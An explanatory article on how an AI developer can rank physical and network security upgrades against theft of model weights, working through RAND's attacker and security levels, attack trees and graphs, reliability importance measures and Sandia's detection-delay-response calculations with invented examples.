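# Ranking physical and cyber security upgrades against theft of frontier model weights

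## What is being protected, and why upgrades have to be ranked

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are mostly very large files of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over weeks or months, on thousands of processors, until the model gives useful answers. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. To protect its weights from theft, its developer can spend money on guards, doors, separate networks, staff vetting or limits on outgoing data, and must decide what to buy first. One way to decide is to list the ways a thief could reach the weights, estimate how likely each obstacle is to fail, and rank purchases by how much each lowers the overall chance of theft.

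Many of the terms used publicly to discuss the problem come from the American research organisation RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted both attackers and defences into five grades.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

A model's weights contain the results of all the computing, data and improvements in method that its developer paid for. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids nearly all of that cost. According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, but may be able to infer it from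 the weights.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks of stolen weights to those of openly released models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". States have a further interest because, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a rival that steals weights could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage.

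Theft of a copy differs from theft of an object in two ways that matter for security spending. First, the original stays in place and still works, so the owner may never find out about the theft. Second, a stolen object may be recovered, but nobody can show that the last stolen copy of a file is gone. The damage presumably shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one, but nothing the developer buys afterwards will undo it, so the developer has to rely mainly on prevention.

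The size of frontier weights, which RAND put at terabytes in 2024 and expected to grow, makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. It also makes weights better suited to a barrier-by-barrier analysis than an AI company's other secrets, because a developer can keep them in a few known places and assess the barriers around them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to research ideas and find them much harder to contain, because someone can pass on an idea in conversation or pick it up from a glance at a screen.

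Rivals can also imitate a model without touching its weights, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million such exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. RAND counts distillation among the attacks that a developer should worry about. But the ranking method does not cover it, because the questions arrive through the public service and the weights stay where they are, so guards and doors cannot prevent it.

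### The basic terms

Suppose a bakery keeps the recipe for its best-selling cake in a locked drawer. A burglar could force the street door, open the drawer, photograph the recipe and leave the original behind.

An *entry point* is a place where an attacker can start. For the bakery, it might be the street door or an assistant who has keys. For an AI developer, it might be a gate, a staff laptop, a supplier or an employee's own access. A *barrier* is anything the attacker must get past to reach the prize or carry it out, such as the lock on the drawer. A *route* is the sequence of barriers from one entry point to a completed theft. The *breach probability* of a barrier is the chance that a given attacker who reaches it gets past it, so the figure for the drawer lock applies only to burglars who are already inside the shop.

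If the burglar gets through the street door in 50% of attempts and, once inside, opens the drawer in 40% of cases, he succeeds in 20% of attempts. If the baker then fits a better lock to the drawer, cutting its breach probability from 40% to 10%, the chance of theft falls from 20% to 5%. The lock is an *upgrade*, a purchase or change that lowers one or more breach probabilities. Its *gain* is the fall in the total probability of theft, here 15 percentage points.

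Those 15 points hold only if the burglar is the only threat. The baker's assistant has a key to the drawer, so the new lock wouldn't stop her. Requiring staff to leave their phones in a locker during the shift might stop her, but it wouldn't stop a burglar. So the baker can't say which purchase is better until he has some idea of who is likely to come, and by which route.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

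RAND grades attackers by *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5, and protection by *security level*, from SL1 to SL5. A system's security level corresponds to the strongest class of attacker it can likely thwart. The figures below for people, time and money, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, are rough upper limits for a single operation.

- OC1 is an amateur attempt, by one person with limited professional expertise who spends several days and $1,000, and a system at SL1 can likely thwart it.
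- OC2 is an opportunistic effort by one capable professional with several weeks, $10,000 and some tools of their own, and SL2 likely stops most of these.
- OC3 takes in both a criminal group of ten experienced professionals, with several months and $1 million, and an insider with far fewer resources but real access, and SL3 is the level that can likely thwart either.
- OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state-backed group, with 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and state help such as intercepted communications, and SL4 likely defeats most of them.
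- OC5 is one of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, with 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public, and for SL5 RAND claims only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals or is used by a thief. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 addresses and adds them at SL3, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. It puts insiders and criminal hackers in one class because a robust defence against either costs about the same, but notes that the measures overlap only in part. A developer could therefore spend heavily on its way to SL3 and improve its defences against only one of the two.

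RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

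Security levels are also coarse planning tools. RAND describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum and does not define "likely thwart" numerically. Two developers at SL3 may have quite different chances of having their weights stolen, and a developer may reduce its risk considerably without changing level.

### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and the accounts in other outlets do not name the assessors.

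Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considers well short of what China's capabilities require. Gupta's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, also includes remarks by Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

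Anthropic did not dispute the general picture. It said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task requires companies and governments to work together. According to a spokesperson cited in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and placed strict limits on the computers its developers use. OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

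Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a precise grade, and "just below SL3" could mean many things because the level includes dozens of measures. The broader claim, that these defences would not hold against a capable state, is better supported because Anthropic had already conceded it. Gupta writes that the company acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about insiders deserves as much attention as the one about China, because protection against insiders begins at SL3 and a company slightly short of that level may fall short on that protection.

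### The record of thefts

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier developer's closed systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025, and news searches covering June to December 2026 found none either. ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

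However, RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. The later tally of thefts leaves these cases out, perhaps because RAND describes the models as "leaked".

Intruders may also have come close to the weights. In April 2025, Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, said they had learned of an attack on a large American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report* gives their account, which doesn't name the company or specify what was stolen. In September 2026, International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* described how researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code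 during security testing. A month later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that friendly testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack messaging system through weaknesses in third-party software. Private code and staff messages are not weights, but a thief could have used the same openings as first steps towards stealing them.

A count of zero known thefts is perhaps somewhat reassuring about criminals, since a gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself. It is weak evidence that states have stolen nothing. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by the more advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an empty record is consistent with either no thefts or a few very skilled ones. It also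 gives developers no rate from which to estimate their risk.

### Why the purchases need an order

A developer that accepts all this still has to choose which measures to adopt first, because no company can do everything at once. RAND's overview lists for the five levels contain more than 150 measures, roughly 100 of them at SL3 or below, ranging from password rules to guarded data centres and background monitoring of staff. Many are stricter versions of earlier ones, and any real building or network would need others specific to it. Security engineers are scarce, some changes take years, and the strongest measures slow down the research that funds them. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run gives some sense of the slowdown, and Rosen expects that isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and cutting employees' access would slow development further.

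The levels supply a rough order, since RAND generally advises organisations to put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next. But SL3 alone adds some forty new measures, with no indication of which to buy first. RAND also warns that further investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. A company that patches its software faster each year, for example, remains just as exposed to an employee who takes a bribe.

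Expert opinion does not settle the order of upgrades either. RAND's interviewees agreed more readily on which measures belong at each security level than on which reduce risk the most, and they disagreed more at the higher levels. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know which upgrades reduce risk the most. Ranking them by gain is an attempt to find out, by estimating which routes to theft each purchase affects and how much it lowers the total probability of theft. There appears to be no published ranking of this kind for a named frontier developer. The closest is RAND's set of expert scores for how feasible each type of attack is for each class of attacker.

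## How routes and barriers become a ranking

A developer needs a map of the routes to its weights before it can rank upgrades by gain. Physical security teams draw this map as an adversary sequence diagram, and network security teams draw it as an attack tree or attack graph. The same arithmetic works on all three, so a developer can rank a fence and a firewall on one list.

### Maps of guarded sites

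Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory best known for its work on nuclear weapons, developed the adversary sequence diagram. *Safeguards System Design Methodology*, by the Sandia engineers Winblad and Cravens (1977), discussed it as a tool for protecting nuclear material. *SEAPATH, a Microcomputer Code for Evaluating Physical Security Effectiveness* (Key, Darby and Simpkins, 1986) described a program that analysed the diagrams on a small computer. Sandia has since developed PathTrace, which lets a site's owner try out upgrades on a model before paying to install them.

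Sandia National Laboratories' *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a module from a 2007 training course, explains how to draw an adversary sequence diagram. The analyst divides the site into nested areas, from the land outside the gate to the enclosure around the target. A protective layer separates each area from the next, and the analyst lists every item in it that an intruder might go through, such as a gate, a fence, a door or a wall. The intruder has to defeat one item in every layer to reach the target, so each item is a barrier, and any choice of one item per layer is a route.

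Even a small site has many routes. The course's sample facility has two items in its outermost layer, three in each of the next two layers, two in each of the two after that, and a single vault at the centre, which makes 72 ways in. A thief also has to leave, perhaps by a different route, so there are 72 × 72, or 5,184, combinations of entry and exit. Analysts can reduce the number of routes by merging items in the same layer that protect equally well, or by dropping layers that offer little security and probably won't improve. They can also aim to stop the thief before he removes the target, a stricter goal that leaves only the ways in to consider.

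The layers of a real building don't always nest neatly. If a storeroom shares a wall with the corridor outside its guarded anteroom, an intruder can break through that wall and bypass the anteroom. Sandia's analysts draw such a shortcut as a "jump", a line that bypasses a layer. If a developer leaves this jump off its map, it will credit the anteroom with stopping intruders who never enter it.

### Maps of networks

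A network isn't laid out in layers from an outer fence to a central vault, so it often makes sense to work backwards from the attacker's goal. In *Attack Trees*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999) did this with a tree that has the goal at the top, such as opening a safe, and the ways of achieving it on the branches below. An OR node joins alternatives, such as cutting the safe open or learning the combination, and the attacker needs only one of them. At an AND node the attacker needs every branch. For example, a thief who hopes to overhear the combination has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it.

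The analyst then gives each of the lowest branches a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches combined. Schneier's imaginary safe costs $20,000 to open without special equipment, because the cheapest method is to bribe someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay enough to make a bribe cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threats are now cheaper than bribes. Any upgrade's benefit can be limited in the same way, because attackers can still use routes that avoid it.

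Drawing the tree can also change people's minds about where the weakness lies. Users of the email encryption program PGP generally worried about the length of its keys. On Schneier's tree, breaking the encryption was much harder than several other ways of reading the message, so longer keys made hardly any difference. He also warned that analysts forget things, and advised them to have someone else add to the tree and to repeat this, possibly over several months.

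An attack graph covers a whole network and records what each step of an intrusion requires and what it makes possible. Early versions showed only whether an attacker could reach a target. In 2008, *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, by Wang, Islam and colleagues, added probabilities. It gave each step an individual score, the probability that an attacker who has everything the step requires can and will carry it out. It then used these scores to calculate a cumulative score for each step, the probability that an attacker reaches and carries out that step in the given network.

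In Wang and colleagues' toy network, an attacker can take over a file server in two steps, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, or in a single harder step with a probability of 0.1. The two-step route works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability that at least one route works is 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.748, where the subtraction avoids double-counting attackers who manage both. Wang and colleagues interpret these numbers as fractions of all the attackers who try to break into the network, so a step can score low because few attackers have the skill for it or because few would bother to try it.

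A barrier's place on the map can matter more than how weak it is. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, described a database that outsiders can reach only through a web server. They put the chance of taking over the web server at 0.2 and the chance of then reaching the database from there at 0.6, which makes the chance of getting the data 0.12. The flaw in the database scored 8.5 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale, yet it may add little to the overall risk because it is so hard to reach. RAND's feasibility scores for attacks on AI developers also rate each type of attack separately, so they can help fill in a map but don't show how steps combine.

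### From map to probability

On all of these maps, a route succeeds only if every barrier on it fails, and theft succeeds if any route does. Let *p* stand for the breach probability of a barrier. Multiplying the *p*s along a route gives the chance that the route succeeds, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that it fails. Multiplying the chances of failure across all the routes gives the chance that no theft happens. The chance that one does is then

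P = 1 − ∏(1 − ∏p)

where ∏ means "multiply together". The inner ∏ runs along the barriers of one route and the outer ∏ runs across the routes.

*Core Collapse* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, uses the same formula to explain why attackers tend to have the advantage. If a route has three barriers that each fail 10% of the time, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting through, so adding barriers helps the defender a great deal. But with 100 such routes, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least one. The Alliance stresses that these figures are illustrative, and it doesn't think anyone could measure the real ones cleanly.

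In another of its examples, one route has about a one in a billion chance of success and another has a 0.045% chance. The total is effectively 0.045%, so money spent on further securing the first route would be wasted. The number of routes a developer has closed is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the weights are. Closing one route that leads almost directly to the weights may reduce the risk more than closing dozens that hardly anyone could complete.

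The formula treats each route as a separate attempt, so the analyst should list routes separately only where the attempts are separate, as when different people make them. Different options for the same attempt belong together as one route. Suppose a burglar picks one of the 72 ways into Sandia's sample facility and has a 1% chance of success whichever he picks. The chance of a break-in is 1%, but entering all 72 ways in the formula as separate routes would give just over 50%. The formula also treats routes as independent, although routes that share a barrier or an attacker aren't quite.

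### An invented developer

The following example is invented. Its numbers describe no real company and nobody measured them. They are round figures that make the sums easy to check. The developer has three routes to worry about:

- An outsider who comes to the site must get past the fence and guards (0.2), the door of the data hall (0.2) and hardware that protects the weights stored on it (0.25). This succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%.
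- An outsider who comes over the network must gain a first foothold (0.8), cross the separation between the company's ordinary systems and the environment that holds the weights (0.25), get the weights through the weight interface (0.4) and send them out past the outbound limit (0.5). This succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4%.
- An insider already has access. The chance that there is a willing one is 0.05, and that person then faces the same weight interface (0.4) and outbound limit (0.5). This succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

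The weight interface is the software that lets people and programs use the model without reading out the raw file. According to RAND, most work with weights doesn't require flexible access to the whole file, so a developer can offer an interface that resists copying. The outbound limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which is useful because the file is so large. The example leaves this limit off the on-site route, where the thief would carry the hardware away, and counts only the barriers to getting in.

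The insider's 0.05 is the chance that a thief exists during the period the analysis covers, whereas the other numbers are chances that a thief gets past a barrier. It enters the formula the same way they do.

Putting the three routes together gives

P = 1 − (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.99) = 0.059

or 5.9%. Simply adding the routes would give 6.0%, and the difference is the small chance that more than one of them succeeds. When the probabilities are this low, adding is a good enough check on the arithmetic.

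### What each upgrade gains

Suppose that the developer can buy an upgrade that halves any one of these probabilities. Halving the outbound limit's breach probability, from 0.5 to 0.25, lowers the network route to 2% and the insider route to 0.5%. The total falls from 5.9% to 3.5%, a reduction of 2.4 points. Halving the weight interface's probability also reduces the total by 2.4 points. Halving the probability for either the foothold or the separation reduces it by 2.0 points. Halving the probability for the fence, the hall door, the protected hardware or a willing insider reduces it by only 0.5 points.

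There are so many ties because the chance of completing a route is a product, and halving any factor halves the product. On the network route, cutting the foothold from 0.8 to 0.4 helps as much as cutting the separation from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the first barrier is feeble and the second fairly strong. The usual advice to fix the weakest link doesn't fit barriers on the same route, because any one of them can stop the thief, whereas a chain needs every link to hold. It is better advice for choosing between routes. The network route is the weakest part of this developer's defences, so barriers on it deserve attention first.

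If only one route uses a barrier, halving an attacker's chance of getting past it reduces the overall probability of theft by roughly half of that route's probability. Halving the chance of gaining a network foothold therefore helps about four times as much as halving the chance of getting past the fence, because the network route is four times as likely to succeed as the on-site route.

Upgrading a barrier shared by two routes does even more, because halving its breach probability halves the risk from both. Halving the outbound limit's breach probability lowers the total as much as halving both the chance of a foothold and the chance of a willing insider. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly counts egress filtering, which restricts what may leave a network, among the shared defences that work on many attack paths. In the invented example, however, the insider route contributes fairly little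 risk, so improving the outbound limit lowers the total by only half a point more than halving the chance of a foothold. If the better limit cost several times as much, the foothold upgrade could easily be the better purchase.

Suppose the developer has overlooked a fourth route, perhaps through a supplier, with a 4% chance of success. The true total risk is then 9.7%, and the developer has badly underestimated it. If the missing route shares no barriers with the others, the ranking of the known upgrades doesn't change, because the omission scales all of their gains by the same factor of 0.96. The list still lacks the supplier's barriers, however. If the missing route runs through the outbound limit, the limit's true gain is 4.3 points rather than 2.4. A ranking can therefore be correct for the known upgrades even when a missing route makes the estimate of total risk badly wrong, but it tends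 to undervalue barriers close to the weights, because overlooked routes are likely to cross them too.

### Total risk or the worst route

Sandia National Laboratories' course *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) scores a site by its most vulnerable path, not by a total across all paths. Sandia's engineers consider this definition conservative and compare it to the weakest link of a chain. An analyst doesn't have to worry about how finely to divide the map, because 72 equally vulnerable paths count the same as one.

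The invented developer's risk, if scored by its worst route, is 4%, which is the attacker's chance of success on the network route. Halving the chance of getting past any one of that route's four barriers lowers the risk to 2%, so strengthening the outbound limit no longer ranks above making a foothold harder to gain. Halving the chance of getting past the fence or the chance of a willing insider doesn't lower the risk, because the network route is still the worst.

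The method can also reach a point where no single change lowers the worst route. If the developer halves both the foothold and the separation, all three routes are at 1%, and halving any one barrier after that leaves at least one route at 1%.

Sandia National Laboratories (2005) compared two approaches for sites where computers control part of the physical security. It favoured a worst-case approach over one based on expected values, because a worst-case approach can identify and model the path an adversary would most like to take. That seems a good reason if the threat is one capable adversary who can study every route and pick one. It is less convincing for a developer that faces a burglar, a foreign hacking group and a dishonest employee, who mostly can't switch to each other's routes. If the network were the worst route, a worst-case ranking would give the developer no reason to spend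 anything on insiders until it had dealt with the network. The total across routes is probably the better measure for comparing upgrades against a mixture of attackers, though the worst route is worth calculating too.

### Why gains don't add up

Halving the foothold and halving the separation each gain 2.0 points alone, but doing both gains 2.9 points, less than the 3.9-point sum of the separate gains (each is slightly below 2.0 before rounding). Whichever upgrade the developer buys first cuts the network route from 4% to 2%, so the second halves only the remaining 2% and gains about one point.

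If the laptop team and the weight-environment team each calculate the gain from their own proposal separately, both figures will be right, but a manager who adds them will overstate the combined benefit by a third. Adding the separate gains of all eight possible upgrades gives a reduction of 10.7 percentage points, which is impossible because the total risk is only 5.9%.

Upgrades on separate routes don't interfere in this way. Halving both the fence's figure and the chance of a willing insider gains about 0.95 points, almost exactly the sum of the gains from halving each alone. So a developer can roughly add the gains from upgrades on different routes, but not those from upgrades on the same route.

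Recalculating the list after each purchase fixes this. The table below shows the recalculation for the invented developer, which first halves the probability that the outbound limit is breached, then does the same for the weight interface. The developer can halve each probability only once.

| Gain from halving, in points | At the start | After the outbound limit | After the weight interface too |
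|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | 2.4 | bought | bought |
| Weight interface | 2.4 | 1.2 | bought |
| First foothold | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Separation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fence and guards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hall door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Protected hardware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a willing insider | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *Total probability of theft* | *5.9%* | *3.5%* | *2.2%* |

At the start, the foothold upgrade was worth four times as much as the fence upgrade. After two other purchases they are worth the same, because those purchases brought the network route down to 1%, level with the unimproved on-site route. A developer that kept following its original list would buy the foothold and separation upgrades next, without knowing that the fence was now worth as much as the foothold.

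The insider's row moves the other way. At first, reducing the chance of a willing insider was worth as much as improving the fence. By the end, it is worth only about a quarter as much (before rounding), because the interface and the outbound limit now stop most insiders too. Staff vetting and an outbound limit therefore provide partly overlapping gains, even though different departments would probably buy them.

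Buying the best remaining upgrade each time is simple, but it doesn't guarantee the best combination, especially when prices differ. With a short list, the developer can check all the combinations. Eight upgrades make only 28 pairs, and in this example the pair in the table is the best of them.

### Birnbaum importance and proportional importance

So far every upgrade has halved something, but the effects of real upgrades will vary more. A developer may also want to know which barriers matter most before it considers specific products. Reliability engineers have several measures for a similar problem, deciding which part of a machine most deserves improvement.

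Z. W. Birnbaum proposed one in 1969. In lecture slides for a Norwegian university course, Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines it as the rate at which the reliability of the whole system changes when the reliability of one component changes and the others stay as they are. For theft, the equivalent is the rate at which the total probability changes with one breach probability:

Birnbaum importance = ∂P/∂p

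For a barrier on a single route, Birnbaum importance equals the total chance of theft if the barrier always failed minus the total if it never failed. The invented developer's total would be 17.7% if the separation always failed and 2.0% if it never failed. The difference is 15.7 points, so the separation's Birnbaum importance is about 0.16. Each percentage point the developer takes off the separation's breach probability lowers the chance of theft by about 0.16 of a point.

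Proportional importance, which Rausand and other reliability engineers call criticality importance, adjusts this for the size of the breach probability and of the total:

Proportional importance = (∂P/∂p) × p / P

For the separation, this is 0.157 × 0.25 / 0.059, or about 0.66. If the developer lowers the separation's breach probability by 1%, from 0.25 to 0.2475, the total falls by 0.66% of its present value. It also means that about two-thirds of thefts would not have occurred if the separation had held.

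The two measures put the same barriers in very different orders:

| Barrier | Breach probability | Birnbaum importance | Proportional importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a willing insider | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Separation | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Weight interface | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Outbound limit | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| First foothold | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fence and guards | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
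| Hall door | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Protected hardware | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The chance of a willing insider ranks first by Birnbaum importance and joint last by proportional importance. Birnbaum importance compares the effects of cutting each probability by the same number of percentage points, and one point is a fifth of the insider's 5% but an eightieth of the foothold's 80%. Proportional importance compares the effects of cutting each probability by the same percentage, so it gives the same order as the halving exercise.

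A barrier's Birnbaum importance depends on everything except its own breach probability, so the rarity of willing insiders does not affect the insider's score. The insider scores high because little else blocks that route. If a willing insider were certain to exist, the total would be 24%.

Rausand works through the general case of two components that back each other up, as barriers on a route do. The stronger component is more important by Birnbaum's measure, but the two are equal by criticality importance, as the barriers on the network route were.

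A developer choosing between these measures can use the advice that the software company PTC gives its reliability engineering customers. According to PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis*, Birnbaum importance is suitable if the same effort would reduce every probability by the same amount, and criticality importance is better if only the high probabilities can be reduced. PTC's *Birnbaum Importance Measure* adds that Birnbaum importance can give high ranks to events that are very unlikely and very hard to make rarer.

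The chance of a willing insider may well be such an event. Cutting it from 5% to 4% means finding or deterring one in five of the people who would steal, whereas cutting the chance of a foothold from 80% to 79% takes very little. Cutting each chance by the same proportion is a more plausible starting point, though those cuts aren't equally easy either, since the tenth improvement to a fence presumably does less than the first.

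Once the developer has a particular upgrade in mind, it can drop both measures and calculate the gain directly from the new breach probability. Reliability engineers do the same with what Rausand calls a component's credible improvement potential, which is the change in the system's reliability if the component improves to a level that is realistic for its type.

He also defines a plain improvement potential, which is how much the total would fall if the component became perfect, and so the most that any upgrade to it could achieve. If the developer never had a willing insider, the total would fall by 0.95 points. Halving the outbound limit's breach probability lowers the total by more than twice as much, so on these numbers no vetting programme could rank above the outbound limit.

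Both measures assume, as the formula does, that barriers fail independently. Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025) lists independence among the conditions for Birnbaum's measure, and Rausand notes that his definition does not work when components share a cause of failure.

Birnbaum importance may be more helpful for deciding what to research than what to buy. Rausand suggests that engineers start with rough estimates, calculate the measure for each component, and then spend most of their time finding good data for the components that score highest. If the true chance of a willing insider is 10% rather than 5%, the invented developer's total is 6.9% instead of 5.9%. A five-point error in the fence estimate would change the total by only about a quarter of a point. The developer therefore has good reason to check its insider estimate carefully, even though reducing the number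 of willing insiders is near the bottom of its list of upgrades to buy.

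## Barriers that buy time: detection, delay and response

An intruder with the right tools and enough time can get past most fences, doors and walls, so their main use is to delay him until guards arrive. A breach probability leaves out this delay because it only measures how likely he is to get through. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes delay as an increase in the time an intruder's task takes. A limit on outgoing data similarly makes a large file slow, but not impossible, to copy.

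Sandia's EASI method (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) is a way to judge whether a delay is long enough. It calculates the probability of interruption, which is the chance that guards reach an intruder before he finishes. Bennett (1977) presented it as a calculation simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator.

### Three quantities and a deadline

EASI needs a detection probability for each sensor on a route, a delay for each task the intruder has to complete, and a response time for the guards.

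Sandia National Laboratories calculates the probability of detection as the product of three probabilities: that the sensor registers the intruder, that the signal reaches the person who evaluates it, and that this person judges it to be real. A guard who dismisses a real alarm after too many false ones therefore does as much harm as a faulty sensor.

The response time runs from the first alarm signal until enough guards confront the intruder to stop him. It includes checking the alarm, passing on the message, collecting equipment, travelling and taking up positions. Sandia's course advises analysts to use a time that the guards can reliably meet, which is normally longer than their average.

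Delay and detection are of little use without each other. A strong door might hold an intruder up for an hour, but nobody will come if no alarm has sounded. The course calls delay without prior detection "not meaningful", except possibly as a deterrent. An alarm at the last moment is no better, because the intruder will have left before anyone arrives.

The *critical detection point* is the last point on a route at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. Sensors beyond it don't count. If all the times are fixed, the probability of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor up to and including that point detects the intruder:

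Probability of interruption = 1 − ∏(1 − d)

where *d* is the detection probability of each sensor that counts.

### A route through four barriers

Suppose an intruder wants to steal hardware from a data hall. He has to cross a fence, get through an outer door and the hall door, and then remove equipment from a rack, the frame that holds the computers. The numbers in this example are invented, and each sensor acts at the start of its task.

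| Task | Delay | Chance of detection | Time left when the task starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 s | 0 | 400 s |
| Outer door | 60 s | 0.5 | 390 s |
| Hall door | 90 s | 0.8 | 330 s |
| Rack | 240 s | 0.9 | 240 s |

If the guards take 300 seconds to respond, the hall door is the critical detection point, because an alarm there leaves them 330 seconds. The intruder escapes detection at both doors with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the chance of interruption is 90%. If the guards take 350 seconds, an alarm at the hall door comes 20 seconds too late. Only an alarm at the outer door then gives them enough time, and the chance of interruption falls to 50%. The rack has the best sensor on the route, but an alarm there comes too late in both cases.

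Suppose the developer, whose guards take 350 seconds to respond, strengthens the fence so that crossing it takes another 120 seconds. The chance of interruption stays at 50%, because the intruder spends those two minutes before anyone could know about him, and the time left after each later alarm is unchanged. Sasser (1977) points out in *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67* that nothing an intruder does before the first detector affects the result. Adding 30 seconds of delay at the rack instead would restore the 90% chance, because an alarm at the hall door would then leave the guards 360 seconds.

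A fence can still be valuable as a place to mount sensors. In one of Sandia's training examples, a building has a fence without sensors and guards who need four minutes to respond. The guards have a 60% chance of interrupting an intruder. Adding vibration sensors that detect 90% of intruders raises that chance to 96%. If the guards need seven minutes, the same sensors raise it from zero to 90%, because no other alarm on the intruder's route sounds early enough.

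### When the times vary

A drop from 90% to 50% over 50 seconds is somewhat too abrupt to be realistic, because the version of EASI that produces it treats all times as fixed. The Sandia course teaches this version as VEASI. Real intruders and guards are sometimes faster than expected and sometimes slower.

The full method allows for this. It gives each time an average and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the time varies. It also includes the chance that an alarm message reaches the guards, which is multiplied by a sensor's detection probability to give *a*, the chance of a successful alarm. The chance *r* that guards who receive the alarm arrive in time is then approximately

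r = e^(1.7m/s) / (1 + e^(1.7m/s))

where *m* is the average margin, meaning the time the intruder still needs minus the response time, and *s* is the standard deviation of that margin. If the average margin is zero, the guards have a 50% chance of arriving in time. For three sensors,

Probability of interruption = a₁r₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂r₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃r₃

Each term is the chance that a particular sensor raises the first alarm and the guards then arrive in time.

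One exercise in Sandia's course sets every standard deviation at 30% of the average. With that much variation in the data hall example, and with every alarm message getting through, the chance of interruption is about 66% for an average response of 300 seconds and 50% for 350 seconds. The slower response therefore lowers the chance by 16 points, instead of the 40 points found with fixed times. The chance for the faster response falls from 90% to 66% because the guards had only 30 seconds to spare after an alarm at the hall door, so a developer that used fixed times would be far too confident in those guards.

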